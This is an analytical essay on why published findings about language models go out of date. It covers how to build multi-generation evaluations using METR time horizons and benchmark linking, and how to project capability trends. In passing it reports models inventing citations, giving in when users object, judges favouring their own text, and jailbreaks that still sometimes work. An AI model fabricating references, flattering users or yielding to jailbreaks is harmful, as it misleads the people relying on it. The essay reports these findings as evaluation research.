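The fitted trend is a more serious problem for anyone choosing a particular model. Queen and Zou note that a claim can expire while the effect remains strong in some models. If three of four new models never invent a citation and the fourth invents 40% of its citations, their average is 10%, which is below the 11% threshold, but the finding is still true of the fourth model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and concluded that improvement depends on the provider. Conversely,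 an effect may count as "weakened" even though it has disappeared from frontier models, because the panel includes small models.

The old prompts may also no longer measure what they used to. They have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. If a newer model can search the web, a prompt that used to test memory now tests search. Answer keys can also go out of date. If a key from early 2023 lists China as the world's most populous country, the correct answer, India, is now graded as wrong.

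A failure that seems to have gone away can return when the prompts change. ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어* reports that researchers at Nankai and Tsinghua universities had 13 models generate 375,440 citations across 40 fields of computer science. GPT-5 invented 51% of its citations, close to GPT-3.5's 55% in 2023, though the two figures come from different tasks and so don't rule out improvement. The models did worst when citing recent work, and 98.75% of the citations dated 2025 were fake, perhaps because the models had seen few papers from that year. Someone who read only the rerun of Walters and Wilder's prompts would badly underestimate how often GPT-5 could invent references on a harder task.

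One of the expired findings was that models prefer abstracts written by AI. The trend line now points to the opposite preference. The finding counts as expired because the original effect has gone, but an editor who uses a model to screen submissions still has a bias to worry about.

On balance, the reruns are good evidence that most of these 50 findings describe current models poorly. They are much weaker evidence about what percentage of all findings will expire, or about the model a particular reader is using.

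### A loss that shrank but stayed

Users often explain what they want over several messages. Philippe Laban and colleagues tested how this affects performance by giving models the same information either in a single prompt or split across a conversation, on six kinds of task including programming, mathematics and summarising. Performance fell by 39% in the split version. When they tested newer models, from GPT-5 onward, the loss was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

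On the scale Queen and Zou use, 33 divided by 39 gives an e of about 0.85, so most of the effect remains. The biggest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. Laban suspects that the loss is larger in real use, because the simulated users were simple and never changed their minds halfway through. Queen and Zou also found that problems with instructions over several turns had weakened but not disappeared.

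Ordinary scores changed much more. Iacono cites OpenAI's results on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, where scores rose from 33.2% for GPT-4o to 74.9% for GPT-5, although the test set-up also changed. A better model does better in both of Laban's conditions, so the gap between them can remain even when both scores rise a lot.

Such a gap must close once models score almost perfectly in the harder condition. This may be why the finding that models miss facts in the middle of long texts no longer holds, even though it also compares the same model under two conditions. If models find almost every fact wherever it is, a fact's position can't make much difference.

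### Sorting claims before anyone reruns them

Iacono uses the term "claim currency" for how far a conclusion is still supported after models, tools and products have changed. It applies to each claim separately, because a single paper can contain an accuracy score that was out of date before publication and an observation about students' trust that holds for years. Iacono divides claims into four types and suggests how sensitive each is to new models. Iacono hasn't tested whether this scheme predicts when claims go out of date, but the reruns allow a rough check.

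| Claim type | Iacono's expectation | What later evidence shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current capability or ranking, such as an accuracy score | Highly sensitive to new models | Mostly right. Most expired findings were capability failures, but the reversal curse only weakened |
| Behaviour of a deployed system, such as refusals or cost | Highly sensitive to product changes | Mixed. Models no longer fail to answer more often in Arabic than in English, but jailbreaks still work sometimes |
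| Error patterns and mechanisms, such as the habits of AI judges | Variable | Variable. Judges favour their own text more than before and longer answers less |
| Effects on people and institutions, such as trust or learning | Often slower to change | Queen and Zou reran models, not studies of people. Topaz's audit found a worsening problem in journals while models improved |

The third row can hardly fail, since almost any result would count as "variable". Its advice to retest a few typical failures is more useful, because the pattern may persist when the score changes. Mesut Cicek and colleagues found something like this when they asked ChatGPT whether published research supported each of 719 hypotheses. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports that accuracy rose from 76.5% in mid-2024 to 80% a year later. But ChatGPT recognised only 13.6%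 of the unsupported hypotheses the first time and 16.4% the second, so it still agreed with nearly everything. The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 mini. Neither was the best model available at the time, and a frontier model might well have done better.

Reiter argues in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* that scores stay valid for a few months, while qualitative insights about what models can do, where they go wrong and what users need last much longer. In Reiter's view, whether one obsolete model beat another is of little interest. The best score any model reached is more informative, because it shows how close the problem is to being solved. A failure that every tested model shares is the most interesting finding, since it may point to a fundamental limitation of the technology.

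In the Oxford health study that Axios described, members of the public used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario. Those using GPT-4o identified a relevant condition in 42% to 54% of cases, compared with 55% to 67% for a control group that could use a search engine but none of these models. All three models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenario directly. The models had the medical knowledge, but much of it didn't reach ordinary people through conversation.

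Queen and Zou's results support Reiter on scores but not on shared failures. Two qualitative insights about how models go wrong, that they lose facts in the middle of a long text and that they abandon a correct answer when the user objects, no longer hold for newer models. A failure common to every model of 2023 may only mean that those models had similar limitations. Reiter does hedge the claim with "may", and also warns against assuming without solid data that newer models have fixed a problem. The reruns support that warning just as well.

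Reiter's argument holds up better for questions of judgement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how much AI agents agree with human researchers about which papers to cite and which ideas to pursue. Agreement was 22% on citations and 26% on ideas for models released in 2025, compared with 28% and 14% for models released in 2026. All four figures are far below the level of agreement among people. Agreement on ideas also fell between the two years, although one year is a short period over which to test the argument.

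### A sorting rule and its exceptions

Before relying on a claim from an older study, it helps to ask what changes would make the claim false.

- **A better score on a task with a right answer.** Treat rankings, accuracy figures and statements that "AI cannot do X" as history once a stronger generation is out. They may still be true, but they need new evidence.
- **A smaller gap between two conditions.** Keep the direction of the finding and drop its size, unless newer models score close to 100% in the harder condition. In that case the gap has probably gone.
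- **A different preference or habit.** Expect tastes to last longer than mistakes, especially where users reward them, as they do with praise. Check that the direction hasn't reversed.
- **A change in what people or institutions do.** Work out how much of the effect depends on the model's ability. Better models won't remove a fake reference if the author uses an old one and nobody checks.

The Oxford health study shows why readers have to judge each claim in a study separately. GPT-4o's advantage over Command R+ is now only of historical interest. The finding that people did worse with a model than with a search engine needs a rerun, because a better model could reverse it. Some of the model's knowledge is probably still lost before it reaches the user's answer, given that Laban and colleagues found a related loss in models from GPT-5 onward. Reiter's favourite lesson from the study, that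 researchers need to test medical chatbots with real people, doesn't depend on the model.

The rule has exceptions. Choosing random numbers evenly is easy to check, but models got worse at it. The reversal curse concerns questions with right answers, but it has only weakened. In the other direction, giving in when a user objects looks like a social habit, yet that finding expired, possibly because the model had a correct answer to defend. Seven of the ten findings about AI judges also expired or weakened, so preferences are far from permanent.

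The rule also comes from the findings it explains, so it may be less accurate on new ones than it looks. And it describes typical models, which is the wrong standard where a single failure does serious harm. A hospital that lets staff use several models should treat invented citations as a current problem as long as any of those models produces them. If an important decision depends on a claim, repeating a small, pre-chosen part of the study on the model in question (a sentinel rerun) gives better evidence than any sorting rule.

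## Designing an evaluation that covers several generations

A sentinel rerun can show whether a result has changed, but not how fast results are changing or whether the pace is steady. To measure this, researchers need a multi-generation panel, in which several models released over a year or more attempt the same items under the same rules. The main risk is that something other than the models changes, because any such change will look like progress or decline.

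### Choosing the models

For a straight line fitted to scores over time, the standard error of the slope is roughly

σ / (s√n),

where n is the number of models, s is the spread of their release dates and σ is how far scores typically scatter around the line. Five models released six months apart therefore give a slope about four times as precise as five models released six weeks apart. With only two models the line fits perfectly, so there is no scatter to measure and no way to give a margin of error.

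Detecting a change in the rate of improvement takes even more data. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around 2024, but the main limit on its analysis was the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of model releases.

The rule for picking models also determines what the slope describes. *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR adds a model to its time-horizon chart only when it expects the model to push the frontier. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* confirms that METR skips some releases because it can't test everything. This selection is fine for measuring how fast the frontier moves, but a hospital that will always buy the cheaper model needs a separate trend line for cheaper models. Researchers should choose the rule before they see any scores, for example "the public model with the highest ECI score on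 the first day of each half-year".

The main difficulty in covering several generations is that companies withdraw old models. When METR (2026) replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon tasks with version 1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some were no longer available, some had never been near the frontier, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different harness. A team that expects to extend its study should save every answer now so that it can at least rescore the old models later.

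### One harness for all, or the best set-up for each

If every model runs in the same harness, the slope of scores across generations shows how much better the models get at working through that one interface, which is what someone studying the causes of progress needs. An employer usually needs to know what a skilled user could have achieved at each date, which requires giving each model its best set-up.

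Even a common harness can favour some models over others. METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. These differences are within the margins of error, but when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR also altered its usual harness slightly for o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

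Where the budget allows, it's worth running an old and a new model in both an old and a new harness, at least on some of the items. Suppose the results look like this (the figures are invented):

| | 2025 harness | 2026 harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 model | 20% | 30% |
| 2026 model | 40% | 65% |

The best available result rose by 45 points. Changing only the model adds 20 points, and changing only the harness adds 10. The other 15 appear only when the new model runs in the new harness, so there is no single correct figure for the model's share.

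Giving each model its best set-up also means spending the same effort on each. If a team spends a week tuning prompts for the newest model and reuses old prompts for the rest, the slope will partly reflect the extra tuning.

### Hard items in reserve

Saturation eventually makes a panel useless for the most capable models. METR's version 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its upper limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

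The reserve needs tasks that today's best model rarely solves. If the odds of success halve each time a task gets twice as long, and the time horizon doubles every four months, then after 16 months the odds on every task will be roughly 16 times as high. A task that today's best model solves half the time will then have a success rate of 94%, which makes it nearly worthless for comparing models, while one it solves 5% of the time will be at 46%, where it is most informative.

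So a panel meant to last 16 months needs many items that current models almost always fail. With 30 such items, each attempted once, the margin of error around a 50% score is about 18 percentage points; with 100, it is about 10. Even 100 may not be enough, because scores can rise much faster than this calculation predicts. The top score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was also about 5% at launch, and it reached 97.6% fourteen months later. It is therefore safer to include two or three levels of difficulty beyond the current frontier than just one.

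An item that every model fails may also be broken. At least one person should solve each reserve item before a model's failure on it counts as evidence. This is expensive for long tasks. METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

### Reporting the slope

Time horizons have grown by multiplication, so analysts fit the line to their logarithm:

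log₂(horizon) = a + b × date.

If dates are measured in years, b is the number of doublings per year and 1/b is the doubling time in years. METR's version 1.1 gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161 days. At that rate the horizon becomes about 7 times as long each year, though the interval is wide enough to include anything from about 5 to 11 times.

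METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and runs and refitting the line each time. It also samples whole families of similar tasks, because treating all of its roughly 230 tasks as independent would make the interval too narrow. The tasks come from about 80 families, and a model that solves one task will often solve the others in its family (METR, 2026).

The doubling time also depends on the period chosen, which the interval doesn't account for. On version 1.1, it is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. For the whole period since 2019, it is 196 days, with METR using version 1.0 results for the earliest models. Someone who picks the period after seeing the results can more than halve the doubling time, so a report should give results for several periods or justify one in advance.

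Some errors hardly affect the slope of the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor adds a constant to its logarithm, which shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length does change the slope. For instance, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that.

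A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that models overcome equal amounts of difficulty in equal times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaces METR's straight-line link between human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which means that longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result is a good reason to publish the success rate at each level of difficulty alongside the slope.

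### When newer models have practised the task

A newer model may score higher because its developer trained it on tasks similar to those in the test. This differs from cheating with leaked answers, and *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) treats it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. But it makes old and new models hard to compare.

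They tested 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that take several steps. To compare old and new models with the same training compute C, they fitted accuracy A as

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The important number is θ, the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

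Then they gave every model the same additional training (fine-tuning), on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 examples for the mathematics benchmark. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training.

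Two further experiments support that explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only some of the older models put them ahead of the rest by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the gap between generations. This lead vanished once all the models had the same fine-tuning. The second used ARC (unrelated to ARC-AGI-3) and HellaSwag, two benchmarks on which newer models had almost no advantage at equal compute. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers are a poor explanation for that lead, since only the format had changed.

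This comparison doesn't show that progress between generations is mostly test practice. The models had at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the newest are now years old, and the comparison deliberately removes gains from additional compute. Practice also helps users who want exactly that kind of task done. It makes a score misleading only when the score is meant to measure something broader, such as general reasoning.

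The adjustment isn't possible for many panels, because it requires enough training data for the task and permission to fine-tune every model, which companies often don't give for their strongest ones. The ARC experiment suggests an easier check, which is to put some of the items in an unfamiliar format and see whether the newest model's lead shrinks.

### Old answer keys and one-sided questions

Sometimes the mistake is in the test's answer key. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answer keys of five factual benchmarks with what a web search returned in July 2025. Among questions whose answers can change over time, between 24% and 64% of the listed answers were out of date, depending on the benchmark.

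Outdated answer keys can hide progress. GPT-4o mini gave up-to-date answers that were marked wrong on 17% to 24% of these questions, compared with 9% to 15% for the older Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. Age doesn't fully explain the difference, since a still smaller Llama model from September 2024 had rates of about 9% to 11%. Jiang and colleagues tested mostly small models and no reasoning models.

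The 64% looks too high. It comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where even random guesses would disagree with the key only about half the time. The search system also made mistakes, and people confirmed only about 90% of the answers they checked. Even without an exact percentage, a panel can avoid the problem by putting the date in the question ("As of May 2023, which country had the most people?") or leaving out questions whose answers change. Updating the key alone isn't enough, because an older model can't know about events after its training.

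A one-sided set of questions can do even more damage. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the result spread quickly as evidence that GPT-4 was getting worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. When they also tried composite numbers, the March version called almost everything prime and the June version called almost everything composite. The model's default answer had changed, which looks like a total loss of ability when every number tested is prime. The 2.4% score should have raised suspicion, because random guessing would have scored about 50%.

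Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. That change in behaviour matters to anyone whose software relied on the old prompt, but a different prompt might have restored the better answers. Before a panel reports that a newer model has lost a capability, it should balance the possible answers and try more than one prompt.

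### Linking two versions of a benchmark

Any long-running panel will eventually need new items, and the new version may not share the old scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit that also found little public data on closed models' training compute and heavy dependence on a few sources, uses a simple linking equation for models that took both versions:

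g(Y_new) = α + β · g(Y_old) + ε.

Y is the score, g is the chosen scale (such as a logarithm) and ε is noise. If β is 1, the new version shifts every score by the same amount on that scale and leaves the trend unchanged. Any other β stretches or compresses the trend.

Costa compared METR's versions 1.0 and 1.1 using seven models and base-2 logarithms, and found a β of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A doubling on the version 1.0 scale is therefore a 2.3-fold increase on the version 1.1 scale. Version 1.0 gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, which becomes 137 days on the version 1.1 scale without any change in the models. METR's own figure for version 1.1 was 131 days.

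METR's time horizon estimates changed when it updated its tasks from version 1.0 to version 1.1. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon is therefore 16 times GPT-4's on version 1.0 and 59 times on version 1.1. Comparing GPT-4's old score with GPT-5's new one gives 25 times, which is wrong for both versions. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it publishes the two versions separately.

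The value of β also depends on g. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa's slope was 0.976 on a log-odds scale and 1.984 on a logarithmic one. An analyst could report "no distortion" or "severe distortion" from the same scores, so the choice of scale needs a reason that doesn't depend on the result.

Seven models are also too few to detect a moderate distortion reliably. The interval around 1.206 implies a standard error of about 0.07. In a sample this small, a departure from 1 must be about 3.5 standard errors, or roughly 25%, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a 10% departure requires a standard error of about 0.034, roughly half the current one. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of models, halving it takes about four times as many models. Costa's calculation gives 31 common models for the METR link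 and 23 for the MMLU link, assuming the noise and the spread of scores stay the same.

Few teams can run 31 models on two versions of a test. They can use fewer if they choose models from across the whole range of old scores, because a wider spread makes the slope more precise. It also helps to keep some tasks the same in both versions. METR kept 155 of its 170 original tasks and left 102 of them unchanged, so a comparison on only those 102 would show how much of the new trend comes from the changed tasks. Teams that can do neither should keep the two series separate.

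### When the evaluation involves people

In studies of how much AI helps people, the participants change along with the models. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the results an unreliable guide to the true effect.

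The study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, for a true average of 35%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks in the second group, the trial will find a saving of about 27%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, is consistent with this effect. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which they had the most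 reason to withhold.

Measuring time had also become harder, because developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while the agent was running, which made it unclear how many hours to count toward each task. METR believes AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates are likely to be too low. That seems right, given the direction of the selection. But the difference between the two trials' results isn't a rate of improvement, because the pay, the tasks and the way people worked had all changed too.

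METR is considering several replacements. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might reduce refusals. Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all their tasks would stop them from choosing tasks strategically, but would make it even harder to recruit people for the group without AI. Questionnaires are cheap, but METR's first trial showed that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

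For a panel covering several generations, the most useful option on METR's list is probably a fixed set of tasks, which researchers can give to new participants each time a stronger model comes out. This is somewhat less realistic, since people no longer work on their own projects. Researchers could also give the comparison group last year's model instead of no AI. Fewer people would refuse, and the trial would directly measure what the newer generation adds, though it couldn't show whether either model is better than working without AI.

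## Projecting capability from past trends

A panel of models shows how fast capability improved over the period it covers. To forecast next year's capability, an analyst has to choose a scale on which growth looks steady, pick a starting value and a rate, and assume that the rate will hold. The remaining arithmetic is easy, and most disagreements between forecasts come from these choices.

### Scores that can't pass 100%

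Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 5% to 20% in a year. A straight-line projection adds 15 points every year, giving 35% and then 50%. This assumes that every point on the scale is equally hard to gain. A little over five years after the 20% score, the projection also passes 100%, which is an impossible score.

A logistic curve, the S-shape behind the capability index, can't do that. It multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same factor each year. At 5% the odds are 5/95, or 0.053, and at 20% they are 20/80, or 0.25, so the factor is 4.75. The next two years are then:

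- 0.25 × 4.75 = 1.19, which is a score of 1.19/2.19, or 54%
- 1.19 × 4.75 = 5.64, which is a score of 5.64/6.64, or 85%

The same two measurements therefore give a forecast of either 50% or 85% after two years. The logistic curve is usually the better default, because scores tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest questions are left.

The logistic projection is also more sensitive than the straight line to small errors in low scores. If the benchmark has 100 questions, the first score was five correct answers. With three correct, the logistic projection for the next year would be 67%, and with seven it would be 45%. The straight-line projection would only move between 37% and 33%. Faulty questions matter less. If a tenth of the benchmark's questions can't be answered correctly, the two-year logistic projection drops from 85% to 78%.

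Neither curve helps when the rate of improvement changes. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 4.17% in June 2026, and extending either curve to November 2026 gives between 5% and 6%. The actual top score that month was 41.3%, from Fable 5.2.

### Doubling times

A time horizon has no upper limit, so analysts usually project it with a doubling time:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d),

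where H₀ is today's horizon, t is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR's original estimate, from March 2025, was seven months.

At the faster rate, the horizon doubles 3.33 times in twelve months, growing tenfold from 27 hours to about 270. At the slower rate, it doubles 1.71 times and reaches 89 hours. The same rates also give the time needed to reach a chosen horizon. Growing from 27 hours to 160, roughly a month of full-time work, takes log₂(160/27) = 2.57 doublings, or about 9 months at the faster rate and 18 at the slower.

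Adding the two doubling times from version 1.1 of METR's tasks and starting all four from 27 hours gives this:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon after 12 months | Months to 160 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 89 hours | 18 |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023, version 1.1 tasks | 186 hours | 11 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 272 hours | 9 |
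| 2.9 months | Models since 2024, version 1.1 tasks | 463 hours | 7.5 |

The tasks changed between the first estimate and the latest one, which may explain part of the difference. METR had little choice but to change them, since it had warned on its time-horizon page since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old tasks. As a crude check, the best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and growing from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months means one doubling every 4.2 months. This figure also mixes two sets of tasks, but it is much closer to 3.6 months than to 7.

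Errors in the starting horizon distort a forecast less than errors in the growth rate. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 when it left out the publicly available tasks, and to 9 when it counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. The added passes lowered the horizon because removing failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

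Halving the starting horizon delays every later date by only one doubling time, or 3.6 months. But an error in the growth rate shifts the dates more the further ahead the forecast goes.

Errors that affect only the newest models are worse, because they change the slope of the trend line. METR thinks that noise in its estimates of how long tasks take people may have inflated the latest time horizons by about 30%, though this figure is very uncertain. Suppose the horizon appears to have doubled every four months for two years. If the last value should be 30% lower, the real doubling time is 4.4 months.

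The forecast also depends on the success rate required. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% success, but the 80% horizon is much shorter. If it is an eighth as long, someone who needs 80% reliability has to wait three more doublings, which is 11 months at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one.

### Projecting the capability index

Ho and colleagues calculate each model's capability C from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates. Even so, the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

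GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 in 2025, and three more years of growth at 0.55 a year would bring the frontier to 4.3. Ho and colleagues project about 4.4 for October 2028. The units mean nothing by themselves, but the increase is nearly twice the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

They also convert capability into a time horizon, using models that have both:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, compared with the 2.3 or 3.6 hours that METR measured on its two sets of tasks. An increase of 0.55 a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which is a doubling about every four months. (The main text of the paper says five months, but its footnote works out four.)

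The conversion to a time horizon is less reliable for 2028. Ho and colleagues report a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. Putting C = 4.4 into the printed formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 calendar weeks, and neither matches the reported 17. An extra 0.1 in C makes the horizon 45% longer, and the models used to fit the formula had horizons of a few hours at most. The projected index value is a reasonable continuation of the trend, but the figure in weeks is only a rough order of magnitude.

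### Whether growth has been steady

A single straight line fitted to capability data since 2023 probably understates the recent pace of improvement. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier models only, then checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. On three measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), a pair of lines predicted best, with one line for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

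The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, which is unlike the conditions developers have been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

Ho and colleagues found a similar break in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 units to 0.69. This finding is weak evidence on its own, since their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But the choice between the two rates matters a lot, because three years after GPT-5 the older rate leads to 3.7 units and the newer one to 4.7.

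It is much harder to tell whether growth stepped up once or is still speeding up. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well in Epoch AI's test as the pair of lines. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's task results, found that four shapes fit equally well, including one that levels off. The forecast dates depend heavily on which shape is used. If the horizon keeps a constant doubling time, it reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. If growth accelerates along a quadratic curve, it gets there between mid-2028 and early 2032.

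### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the exponential growth of AI capabilities might be close to slowing. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

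On an S-curve, the inflection point is halfway to the ceiling. METR estimated 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, frontier models on either side of the inflection date, so the ceiling would be around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, had already reached 289 minutes on the same tasks, although the confidence interval was very wide. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and the best models are now at 27 hours. Even allowing for the changes in METR's tasks, the simple S-curve was wrong.

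Ge and colleagues say that comparing their curve's mean squared error of 27 with the 340 for METR's exponential isn't fair. They minimised the error in minutes, whereas METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. When error is measured in minutes, a 20-minute miss counts the same for GPT-5, whose horizon is over two hours, as for GPT-4, whose horizon is a few minutes. The newest models therefore determine the shape of the curve.

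The second model treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The base model's inflection point was in November 2024, and reasoning's was projected for 6 June 2026. When one technology levels off, the other can keep overall capability growing quickly, so a series of S-curves may look exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving.

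This version gives much the same forecast as METR's trend until July 2026 and then flattens. So far the flattening hasn't appeared. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update still found exponential growth in some capabilities. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index, 16 points more than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. That is about 15 points a year, slightly faster than the average since 2022. But five months is a short time to detect flattening, and the general argument that growth depends on new technologies could still be right.

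METR rejects S-curves for a different reason: when the data cover only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in them move the ceiling enormously. The growth rate on an S-curve is

r(1 − H/K),

where r is the initial rate, H is the horizon and K is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than at the start, and nobody could detect that when individual horizons are uncertain by a factor of two.

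A possible ceiling is also a reason to doubt confident exponential forecasts. Suppose the time horizon is 27 hours and currently doubles every 3.6 months, but growth slows as it approaches a ceiling of 270 hours. The horizon would be 160 hours after one year and 256 hours after two, whereas continued exponential growth would take it to 272 hours and about 2,700 hours. Today's data can hardly rule out such a slowdown.

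### Chips, data and money

A curve fitted to dates says nothing about causes. A shortage of something developers need would be a better reason to expect a slowdown, and for training compute Ho and colleagues provide a rough estimate of its size. They model capability as

C = k log F + b,

where F is the compute used in training, k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. With compute held fixed, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year. In the horizon conversion, that lengthens the doubling time from about 4 months to 7.5, so a halt in compute growth would bring back something like METR's original trend and not a plateau.

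The 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, because the estimate of k comes from only three families of Llama models. The 0.3 is also based on the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace. Researchers need chips to try out new algorithms, so a severe shortage would probably slow that progress too.

Some spending can't keep growing at its present rate. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Another year at that pace would bring the figure to about $780,000 a day.

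Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Suppose (again, with invented figures) that it uses 2% of a developer's training compute, and that this amount grows tenfold a year while total training compute grows threefold. Its share reaches 7% after one year, 22% after two and 74% after three. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total. Progress that came from moving compute into reinforcement learning would then slow down even without a chip shortage.

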